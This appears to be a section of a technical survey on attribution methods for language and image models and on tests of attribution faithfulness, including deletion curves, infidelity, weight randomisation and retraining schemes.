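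A deletion test of these methods removed the top-ranked text and measured how much the output changed. The table shows the average change as up to 20% of the tokens are removed, so higher values are better. PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP library, gives the same score to every token in a cluster. The models are DistilBART (306 million parameters), Flan-T5-Large (770 million) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion).

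| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

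C-LIME beat leave-one-out in every row. The difference was about 3 points on Flan-UL2, the one model that returned only text, but at most 1.3 points on the two smaller models, and leave-one-out needs the fewest calls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe C-LIME as consistently the best method, although L-SHAP beat it in one row and tied with it in another.

They also showed explanations of ten summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners, who judged attributions from BERTScore more faithful than those from log probabilities. The automated tests had not shown this difference. Participants had no significant preference between sentence scores and the finer mixture. The researchers acknowledge that the study measures how people perceive an explanation, not how accurate it is.

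Finer units may even be less useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether MExGen's attributions help a second language model predict how the first will answer another question about the same passage. They used 1,204 question pairs and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Naming the highest-scoring sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the highest-scoring token changed it by −1.1 to 0.6 points.

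The model's own step-by-step reasoning raised the share of correct predictions by 18 to 24 points. Much of that gain came from information about the passage rather than about the particular model. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B raised the share by 24 points for its own answers and by 18 points for the other models' answers.

### ContextCite

Leave-one-out spends most of its calls on sentences that have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that even a long context usually contains only a few sentences whose removal changes the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. ContextCite uses this to get by with fewer calls than there are sentences:

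1. Draw a random mask $z$ that keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, and delete the others from the context.
2. Run the model and record the log-odds $y$ of the original answer.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, with a penalty on large coefficients.

The fit, a standard technique called LASSO, minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

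up to a constant factor. The coefficients $w_i$ are the attribution, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets most of them to exactly zero. Without it, 32 results could not determine the coefficients for 98 sentences, because infinitely many combinations would fit perfectly. The penalty selects a combination with few influential sentences. In an example with this many sentences and an answer about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite needed only 32 masks to find the two sentences that mattered.

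Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite mainly on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log probability of the answer fell. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. It cannot beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, since leave-one-out by definition finds the sentence whose removal causes the largest drop.

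Repetition explains how ContextCite can do better than leave-one-out with three or five. Suppose two sentences each give a probe's launch date, and either one is enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. ContextCite's random masks sometimes remove both, so a linear fit without the penalty would give each half the credit.

The researchers also tested ContextCite on responses they had caused by planting instructions in the context, an attack called prompt injection. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it finds a single dominant cause, which is easier than dividing credit among several weaker ones.

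*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens, and also relies on only a few parts of the text being important. If an answer draws equally on 50 sentences to summarise them, 32 masks may not be enough. A user can check this by running the language model on additional masks and comparing its outputs with the linear model's predictions.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

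Linear scores also can't show whether the model needs both of two sentences or only one of them. Suppose a second question needs two facts, each in its own sentence, and the model can answer only when it sees both. If we count a correct answer as 1 and any other as 0, the linear fit gives each sentence 0.5. It also gives 0.5 to each of the two sentences that repeat the same launch date, even though the model can still answer that question with one of them removed and can't answer the second question if either fact is missing.

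Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, recover interactions as well as separate effects. They write the output for any mask as a sum over sets of features:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. Each coefficient $F(T)$ measures the joint effect of the features in $T$. The pair's coefficient is 0.25 for the two sentences that the model needs together and −0.25 for the two that repeat each other, so the sign distinguishes the two cases.

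For "not bad film", the coefficients are −0.1 for the empty set, −0.2 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.3 for the pair. A negative coefficient for a single word means the word raises the output on average. The best linear fit differs from the model's output by exactly 0.3, the pair's coefficient, on every mask.

With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs and over eight trillion sets of five, too many for SPEX to test one by one. Suppose only one coefficient, $F(T)$, is nonzero. Then showing or hiding a feature reverses the sign of the output if the feature is in $T$ and has no effect otherwise. Switching each feature in turn would identify $T$ in 1,001 calls. SPEX instead switches groups of features chosen with an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing damaged messages. About 50 of these group switches are enough to identify any set of up to five features.

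Real outputs mix many coefficients. SPEX therefore uses 256 masks whose outputs it can convert into 256 separate sums, each containing a different part of the coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one, which SPEX can decode. It subtracts each decoded coefficient from the other sums and tries again. It does all this for three different random divisions, so the number of calls is about

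$$3 \times 256 \times 5 \times \log_2 d$$

or 38,000 for 1,000 features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of language model calls by using a pattern in the interactions between features. In two tasks with 20 examples each, when a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, the same set with one feature removed also had one more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because each branch adds one feature to those above it. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, trains a set of trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the coefficients from the trees without calling the model again. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the trees' accuracy.

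Both papers measure faithfulness by how well the coefficients predict the model's output on new random masks:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared prediction error}}{\text{variance of the outputs}}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. For "not bad film", the best linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.31, and adding the pair raises it to 1.

| Method | Language models tested | Features per input | Result |
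|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX | DistilBERT (66 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B | up to about 1,000 | up to 20% more faithful than methods without interactions |
| ProxySPEX | DistilBERT, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 64 to 512 | about 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO |

Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needed about ten times as many calls as ProxySPEX for the same faithfulness on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. With fewer calls, SPEX often did worse than plain LASSO. Their experiments used between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ calls. For the question-answering inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, this is 768 to 7,168 calls, compared with 65 to 129 for leave-one-out. At 1,000 features, even the smallest setting would take 20,000 calls, about half of what SPEX uses, so the tenfold reduction may not hold for very long prompts.

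The reported $R^2$ for SHAP scores was also negative, but Shapley values can correctly divide the credit for one output and still have a negative $R^2$ when we add them up to predict masked outputs. For example, the exact Shapley values for "not bad film" have an $R^2$ of −0.38.

Interactions between words can explain mistakes that scores for individual words leave unclear. Kang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that a runaway trolley was heading away from five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error most strongly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

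Even a correct list of interactions can be hard to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers struggle to interpret complex combinations of words. The paper also notes that the human labels used to check SPEX only marked which text was relevant, so they cannot confirm how the parts combine.

### CAGE

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. In a maths problem, the model might first use two sentences of the prompt to calculate a total and then use only that total in the last step. If we mask one of those sentences but keep the written total, the final answer hardly changes, so the sentence receives a low attribution score.

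Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE, published in December 2025. It scores the influence of earlier generated sentences as well as the prompt, then passes their credit back to the prompt. First, any ordinary attribution method produces a score $T_{ij}$ for the influence of each earlier sentence $j$ on each generated sentence $i$. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their sum:

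$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Suppose the first generated sentence depends 0.7 on prompt sentence P1 and 0.3 on P2. The second depends 0.2 on P1, 0.1 on P2 and 0.7 on the first generated sentence. CAGE divides that last 0.7 in the same proportions as the first sentence's own credit:

$$\text{P1: } 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.69, \qquad \text{P2: } 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.31$$

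A method that counts only direct influence would give P1 0.2 and P2 0.1, which is nearly the same ratio. The two methods differ more when the first generated sentence depends mostly on P2. If that sentence depends 0.1 on P1 and 0.9 on P2, CAGE gives P1 0.27 and P2 0.73, but P1 still has the higher direct score.

For longer answers, a single matrix formula adds up every chain of influence:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

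The series ends because text can depend only on what came before it. With leave-one-out as the underlying method, an answer of 20 sentences adds only about 20 calls, because one call with a sentence masked returns the probabilities of all later sentences.

Walker and Ewetz report an average improvement of up to 40% with CAGE, based on one test that used maths problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. The test measured attribution coverage, the share of relevant sentences whose credit lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Across five attribution methods and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

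CAGE raised coverage by 87% on average for two of the five methods, leave-one-out and ReAGent (which replaces text with a language model's suggestions), and by about 9% for the other three. Leave-one-out started from a low level and reached only 0.42 to 0.44 with CAGE, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.58 on Qwen 3 8B without it.

Coverage is also a weak test. If a problem has three relevant sentences and two irrelevant ones, giving every sentence 0.2 gets a perfect score, because 0.2 lies between 0.17 and 0.5. An attribution that ignores the model could therefore score perfectly, and some of CAGE's gain may come from spreading credit more evenly.

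The deletion tests are better evidence. CAGE scored better in every comparison in the main tests, with average improvements of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the maths problems. It lowered the main deletion score for leave-one-out from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better) on a dataset of multi-step questions with Qwen 3 8B. A smaller test on a 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

Two of CAGE's steps discard information. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Dividing the scores by their sum hides how much the prompt mattered overall. If a model answers from memory and two sentences have raw scores of 0.001 and 0.003, CAGE reports 0.25 and 0.75. Walker and Ewetz found that the propagation became unstable without these steps, so the raw scores are worth reporting too.

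A direct check would be to remove a prompt sentence and have the model generate its reasoning again. This includes the sentence's indirect influence without assuming that credit multiplies along a chain, but the model must generate a full answer for each sentence removed, and more than one if it samples tokens at random.

### Probabilistic Attribution

Deleting a token can produce a prompt unlike any the model has seen. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, average over possible replacements instead. The score of prompt token $i$ is

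$$A_i = \log \frac{p(R \mid \text{full prompt})}{\sum_{t} p(t \mid \text{rest of prompt})\; p(R \mid \text{prompt with } t \text{ at position } i)}$$

where $t$ runs through the whole vocabulary. The weights come from the model itself, through Bayes' rule, and depend on the text both before and after the missing token.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.08 with any other. If the rest of the prompt gives the original token a probability of 0.25, the denominator is 0.26 and the score is 1.12. If the rest of the prompt gives it a probability of 0.95, the score falls to 0.05. In both cases, replacing the token would lower the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.08. A token can therefore score near zero because it is easy to guess, even when the answer depends heavily on it.

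In one example, a small Llama model gave a muddled response to a prompt that began with "Passage". The token "age" at the end of that word had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence", which could be the end of "Sentence", above it. When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the response became coherent. Replacing only "age" with "entence", which gives "Passentence", produced the same response.

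The method needs access to log probabilities, and calculating the sum exactly takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 50-token prompt requires about 2.5 million different prompts. The researchers tested eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters on only seven prompts, which is too few to show how well the scores work in general.

### Learned explainers

When a user needs explanations for thousands of inputs, a second model can learn to predict attribution scores from examples with estimated Shapley values. This learned explainer then produces each attribution in a single pass. It can train on noisy estimates because a model that minimises squared error learns the average of many noisy examples. One version for language models predicts each token's score as a linear function of the token's vector representation.

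Training the explainer takes a lot of computation. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) used 12 random feature orders per training example, which takes 1,201 model calls for a text of 100 tokens. The explainer's predictions can also be wrong without any sign of it. In a negative restaurant review, it missed "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

Their method identifies doubtful predictions and spends extra computation on them:

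1. Estimate how unreliable the explainer is on each input. One way is to train several explainers from different random starting points and measure how much their scores vary. Another is to train a model to predict the explainer's error.
2. Choose the share of inputs that will keep the fast prediction, such as 80%, and set the threshold on separate calibration data.
3. For the remaining inputs, estimate the Shapley values by sampling, and take a weighted average with the fast prediction:

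$$\phi = \lambda\,\phi_{\text{learned}} + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how doubtful the input is. Averaging helps because the two sets of scores have different errors. If the errors were unrelated and equally large, weights of one half would halve the squared error. If 80% of inputs kept the fast prediction and the others used 12 orders each, a text of 100 tokens would take about 240 calls on average, not counting training.

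In the restaurant review, the squared error fell from 0.31 to 0.07. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two language models and on tabular data, and report that their unreliability estimates came close to ranking the explanations by actual error. However, explainers trained on the same data can share a mistake, and agreement between them would then hide it.

### Guarantees and test results

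Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing one feature, as long as the answer stays fixed and the model returns its probabilities. Probabilistic Attribution is also exact for the quantity it defines, if the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Neither method guarantees anything about removing several features at once.

For the other methods, the evidence is better test scores. The table estimates the calls for 1,000 sentences from the settings in each paper.

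| Method | Calls for 1,000 sentences | Result compared with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen with C-LIME | 10,000, at ten per sentence | slightly to moderately better in deletion tests |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256, if few sentences matter | as good or better in deletion tests |
| SPEX | 38,000 | tested mainly against LIME, SHAP and interaction methods |
| ProxySPEX | 20,000 to 80,000 | tested against LASSO and SPEX |
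| CAGE with leave-one-out | 1,001 plus one per generated sentence | better in deletion tests on multi-step answers |

Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work and acknowledge that it can fail when the output does not depend on a small number of interactions. The earlier algorithm they based it on failed on every problem they tried. CAGE normalizes its scores to sum to one for each generated sentence, so the sum is not evidence of accuracy. The threshold in Selective Explanations controls how many inputs receive a fast explanation but does not limit the error of any one explanation.

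Sampling can add a guarantee to any of these attributions. To apply the stability test that Jin and colleagues developed for classifiers, someone could keep only the highest-scoring sentences, restore random groups of the others, and check each time whether the model gives the same answer. The test requires a clear rule for when two answers count as the same, but it works with an interface that returns only text.

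## How attributions are tested, and how simple methods score

Since nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, researchers test what should follow from a correct attribution. If the top-ranked features drive the prediction, masking them should change the output. If the scores reflect what the network has learned, replacing its weights with random numbers should change the scores.

### Deletion and insertion curves

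To draw a deletion curve, we mask the features one at a time or in small batches, starting with the highest-ranked. After each step, we record the model's output for the class it originally predicted. To draw an insertion curve, we start from the fully masked input and reveal the features in the same order. The usual summary is the area under each curve, which is the average of the recorded outputs. If $T_i$ is the set of the $i$ highest-ranked features and $N$ the set of all features,

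$$A_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} v(T_i), \qquad A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} v(N \setminus T_i)$$

A good ranking should have a large insertion area and a small deletion area. Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. The table shows the results for every ranking of "not bad film".

| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
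|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| not, film, bad | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| bad, not, film | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| bad, film, not | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| film, not, bad | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| film, bad, not | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.13 |

The best ranking on the insertion curve is "not", "bad", "film". The best ranking on the deletion curve puts "film", which the model ignores, above "bad". Masking "not" lowers the output to −0.6 and masking "bad" next would raise it to 0, so the area under the deletion curve is smaller if "bad" stays visible longer. The difference between the insertion and deletion areas is 0.40 for both rankings, so that measure doesn't distinguish them.

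Missingness bias affects these curves too, and the choice of fill can change which method scores higher. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) tested this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, using the difference between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. When both curves used the same fill, RISE scored higher than Integrated Gradients, whether the fill was zeros (0.267 to 0.191), noise (0.266 to 0.138) or blur (0.198 to 0.160). Their main results use blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, and with that combination Integrated Gradients scored higher (0.332 to 0.253).

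### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Deletion and insertion curves use only the ranking. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the sizes of the scores. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and checks how well the scores predict the resulting drop in the output:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

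Lower is better. In the toy example, each word has a strength of 1, so subtracting 1 removes it, and the predicted drop is the sum of the removed words' scores.

Which method scores better depends on how we draw $I$. If all eight masks are equally likely, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0.36 and the Shapley value has 0.18. Leave-one-out perfectly predicts the effect of removing one word, but it predicts a drop of 1.6 when both "not" and "bad" are missing, and the true drop is 0.4. If we remove only one word at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley value has 0.24.

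DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for a selected set of features $R$:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = f(x) - v(R), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = f(x) - v(N \setminus R)$$

Sufficiency measures how much the output drops when only the selection is visible, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when only the selection is masked, so higher is better. If an explanation may contain just one word, "not" has a comprehensiveness of 1.0 and "film" has 0, which makes sense. But "film" scores better on sufficiency, with 0.4 against 0.6 for "not", even though it has no effect on the output. This happens because "not" alone pushes the output below zero, while "film" alone leaves it at zero.

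According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the disagreement comes not only from measurement error, because "faithful" leaves several choices open: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Those choices must be justified by the intended use.

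Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse a loan, which has to list the principal reasons. A bank has proposed choosing those reasons by their average Shapley-style contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules for such notices support some parts of this procedure but don't justify others.

### Randomising the model's weights

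Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in 2018 that needs no masking. It replaces the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and recalculates the attribution each time. An attribution that reflects what the network has learned should change, so the rule that always gives the first word a score of 1 would fail.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied this test to three image networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper introduces the Routing Game, a family of attribution methods that passes credit backwards through the network much as LRP does. A temperature setting controls how strongly the credit concentrates on the largest contributions. At the standard temperature, which reproduces an existing LRP rule, its attributions before and after full randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.454 on the transformer,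 the highest of all the methods tested. LRP-ε, another LRP rule, had a correlation of 0.341 on VGG-16, even though it was among the best methods on that network in a deletion test.

The researchers also compared the routes along which credit travels through the network. Randomisation changed these routes even for images whose attributions stayed similar. They suggest that combining all the routes into one score per pixel loses this information. This helps explain the failure, but it still affects users because they see only the pixel scores.

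Passing the test proves little, because a fresh random ranking has no correlation with any earlier one and so passes too. Averages can also hide failures. In the tests by Møller and colleagues, Grad-CAM++, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer, had a near-zero average correlation of −0.082 across three convolutional networks, which would count as a pass, but the individual values were 0.240, −0.002 and −0.485. The last value was for VGG16, where pixels that ranked high for the trained network tended to rank low for the randomised one, so the two sets of attributions were clearly related.

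### Planted features and known formulas

Another approach is to create a model for which part of the correct attribution is known. For example, we could add a small yellow square to every cow photograph in a training set, and to no others, then train a classifier on the whole set. We would then add the square to photographs of other animals and check that the classifier predicts "cow". If it does, a good attribution for those predictions should give the square a high score. We can compare the attribution with a random ranking of the pixels. If the square covers 1% of the image, about 1% of the top-ranked pixels in a random ranking should fall on it.

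The classifier has to be checked because it may ignore the planted feature, in which case a low score for the square would be correct. Even a successful test shows only that the method can find a strong, compact shortcut. ContextCite's success in finding planted instructions has the same limit. Natural predictions often depend on many weak features, and finding a yellow square is weak evidence of how a method divides credit among them.

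Knowing the whole model doesn't always settle the correct scores either. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, give the example

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

at the input $(1,1)$ with reference $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero because the gradient is zero along the whole path. Cai and colleagues call this a failure, since changing either feature alone would change the output. Leave-one-out gives each feature −1. But the output is 0 at both the input and the reference, so completeness requires the scores to add up to zero, and two scores of −1 violate it. A test based on a known formula therefore also needs a precise statement of what the scores should measure.

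### Localisation

Localisation tests compare an attribution with an outline of the object that people have drawn. *Playing the Network Backward* uses three measures:

- Attribution localisation is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on the object.
- The pointing game counts an image as a hit if the highest-scoring pixel is on the object.
- Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that are on the object.

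All three tests measure how well an attribution matches human judgement, not how well it matches what the model uses. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful attribution highlights the water and scores poorly, while a program that finds objects without running the classifier could get a perfect score.

The pointing game also counts a hit when several pixels tie for the highest score and only one of them is on the object. An attribution that gives every pixel the same score would therefore always score a hit. KernelSHAP benefited from this rule because it scored groups of similar neighbouring pixels, giving every pixel in a group the same score. It had the best result on ViT-B/16, at 96.1%, but lost that lead when the researchers checked only one pixel, drawn at random from the highest-scoring group.

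Attribution localisation also depends on the size of the object. A uniform attribution scores 0.40 on an image whose object covers 40% of the area, so a score that can indicate good localisation for a small object may be no better than uniform for a large one.

### Retraining after removing the top-ranked features

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with the problem that networks behave strangely on masked inputs. It works as follows:

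1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test data.
2. Mask a fixed share of each image, such as 90%, starting with the highest scores.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after masking the same share at random.

The new network was trained on masked images, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the attribution found the informative features, this network should be less accurate than one trained on randomly masked images. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than random masking.

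Cai and colleagues reproduced this result on three small image datasets. With 90% of the features masked, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all left more usable information than random masking did. But they blame the test more than the methods. ROAR masks the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores survive, and these can be highly informative. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the legs might have a negative score because they are stronger evidence for "horse". With the dog's face masked, a new network can learn to recognise dogs by their legs.

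A feature can have a negative score even when it supports the right class. Suppose the logits for "dog" and "horse" are both 0, and the dog's legs raise them to 1 and 2. The logit for "dog" rises, but its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

A second problem is that ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining data, not what the original network used. If the original recognised dogs only by their ears, a correct attribution would highlight the ears. A new network trained with the ears removed might do just as well using the tail, and ROAR would then count the attribution as a failure.

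Cai and colleagues propose two changes: removing features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keeping the highest-ranked features while masking the rest, so that a good attribution should give high accuracy. To save time, they fine-tune the existing network, or only its last layer, instead of training a new one. Updating only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, is about 100 times faster.

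The table combines both changes by showing the area between two accuracy curves, one with the highest-ranked features kept and one with them removed, with only the last layer fine-tuned. A random ranking would score about zero, because both curves would come from masking random parts of the image.

| Network and data | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
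| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated Gradients now does much better than random on four of the five networks, so the 2019 result doesn't show that these methods are useless. The plain gradient is still no better than random on three of them. Integrated Gradients scored close to random on the Swin transformer, while a version that averages it over noisy inputs scored 30.1 on both ImageNet networks.

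On the three small datasets, all the versions that keep the top-ranked features rank Integrated Gradients first. These versions differ only in how much of the network they retrain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. ROAR ranked Integrated Gradients first on STL-10 and last on MNIST. Cai and colleagues prefer the tests that keep features partly because the results match their expectation that Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad should beat the plain gradient. That reasoning is circular if the test is then used to show which method is best, and the results on the Swin transformer contradict the expectation.

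Tests that keep only the top-ranked features and retrain the network have another possible weakness. An attribution rule could keep a patch in the top left corner of every cat image and one in the bottom right corner of every dog image. A retrained network could then identify the class from the patch's position alone, so the rule would get an excellent score without explaining why the original network made its predictions.

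### Training an explainer on the test itself

Møller and colleagues take the popularity of insertion and deletion curves to its conclusion and optimise them directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce an attribution from the classifier's internal representations, while the classifier itself stays unchanged. Each training step works as follows:

1. The explainer gives every pixel a score.
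2. The method draws a random number $k$, adds random noise to the scores and selects the $k$ highest pixels. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels without replacement, with higher-scoring pixels more likely to come first.
3. It fills the other pixels with zeros, blur or noise, and runs the classifier.
4. It adjusts the explainer to raise the probability of the class the classifier predicted for the full image.

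Each value of $k$ tests one random point on the insertion curve. Selecting or rejecting a pixel is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier, with six values of $k$ per image, 10,000 images and ten passes through the data.

The paper claims that the insertion and deletion areas are equivalent when both use the same fill. This is true for its deletion formula, which masks the lowest-ranked features first. The usual deletion curve masks the highest-ranked features first, and the equivalence then fails, as the rankings of "not bad film" show. The training objective therefore rewards good insertion curves with three kinds of fill and improves the usual deletion curve only indirectly.

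The table gives the difference between the insertion and deletion areas on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The times are averages across the four networks and exclude training.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.008 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.092 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 12.8 |
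| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.004 |

Ra-NEM came first on three networks and fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that it can score lower because, unlike RISE, it predicts the attribution without running the classifier on masked copies of the image. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM takes less total time than RISE, including training, after about 76 images, but the plain gradient needs no training and is nearly as fast per image.

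A high score is weaker evidence for a method trained on the test than for other methods. In the toy example, a search for the best deletion area would return "not", "film", "bad", ranking a useless word second. Image networks offer far more opportunities for such errors, because an optimiser can search for combinations of pixels that cause strange outputs. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, warn that masks optimised pixel by pixel can satisfy such an objective without giving a meaningful explanation. Their method reduces this risk by optimising a smooth outline described by only 13 numbers.

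Some results suggest that Ra-NEM has learned more than how to exploit one way of filling masked pixels. When it was trained with only blur, only noise or only zeros, its score on ConvNeXt stayed between 0.450 and 0.465, compared with 0.468 when it was trained with all three. The score also changed little when the researchers added noise to the input. In another test, they masked pixels in order of their attribution scores until the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, this required masking 17% of the image with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with Integrated Gradients. But this test also masks pixels with zeros, so it resembles the training. A retraining test or a test with a planted feature would provide more independent evidence.

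### Simple methods against elaborate ones

*Playing the Network Backward* gives a broader comparison on ViT-B/16 with 565 test images. The deletion areas cover the first 5% and the first 20% of image values removed, and lower is better. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

| Method | Pointing game | Attribution on object | Deletion, 5% | Deletion, 20% | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
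| Plain gradient | 0.361 | 0.411 | 8.45 | 8.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.513 | 0.458 | 8.37 | 7.93 | more than 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.517 | 8.10 | 7.02 | 1.12 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.565 | 8.29 | 7.50 | 6.71 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.644 | 7.77 | 6.43 | 0.10 |
| Routing Game | 0.825 | 0.711 | 8.27 | 7.48 | 0.17 |
| Routing Game, average of 50 | 0.855 | 0.698 | 8.39 | 7.80 | 8.66 |

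The plain gradient has the worst result in nearly every column, so the extra work in other methods does improve results here. But much of the improvement comes from averaging gradients over 50 noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. SmoothGrad beat the Routing Game when 20% of the values were removed, with 95% intervals of 6.83 to 7.20 for SmoothGrad and 7.31 to 7.64 for the Routing Game. With 5% removed, the intervals overlap. The Routing Game leads only in the share of its attribution that falls on the object.

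The researchers chose this version of the Routing Game for its localisation. Another version, chosen for its deletion results, scored 6.78 at 20%, slightly better than SmoothGrad but with overlapping intervals, and its attribution on the object fell to 0.549. No version achieved both headline results. The researchers also tuned the Routing Game more heavily, trying 672 settings compared with three for SmoothGrad, although they made every choice on a separate set of 50 images.

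The results differ on VGG-16, where the plain gradient's pointing-game accuracy was 0.738 and the Routing Game's was 0.736. In the 20% deletion test, the gradient scored 10.96, clearly better than LIME at 12.62 and KernelSHAP at 12.82. LIME and KernelSHAP may be at a disadvantage because they remove whole groups of neighbouring pixels, which can disrupt an image less than removing scattered ones.

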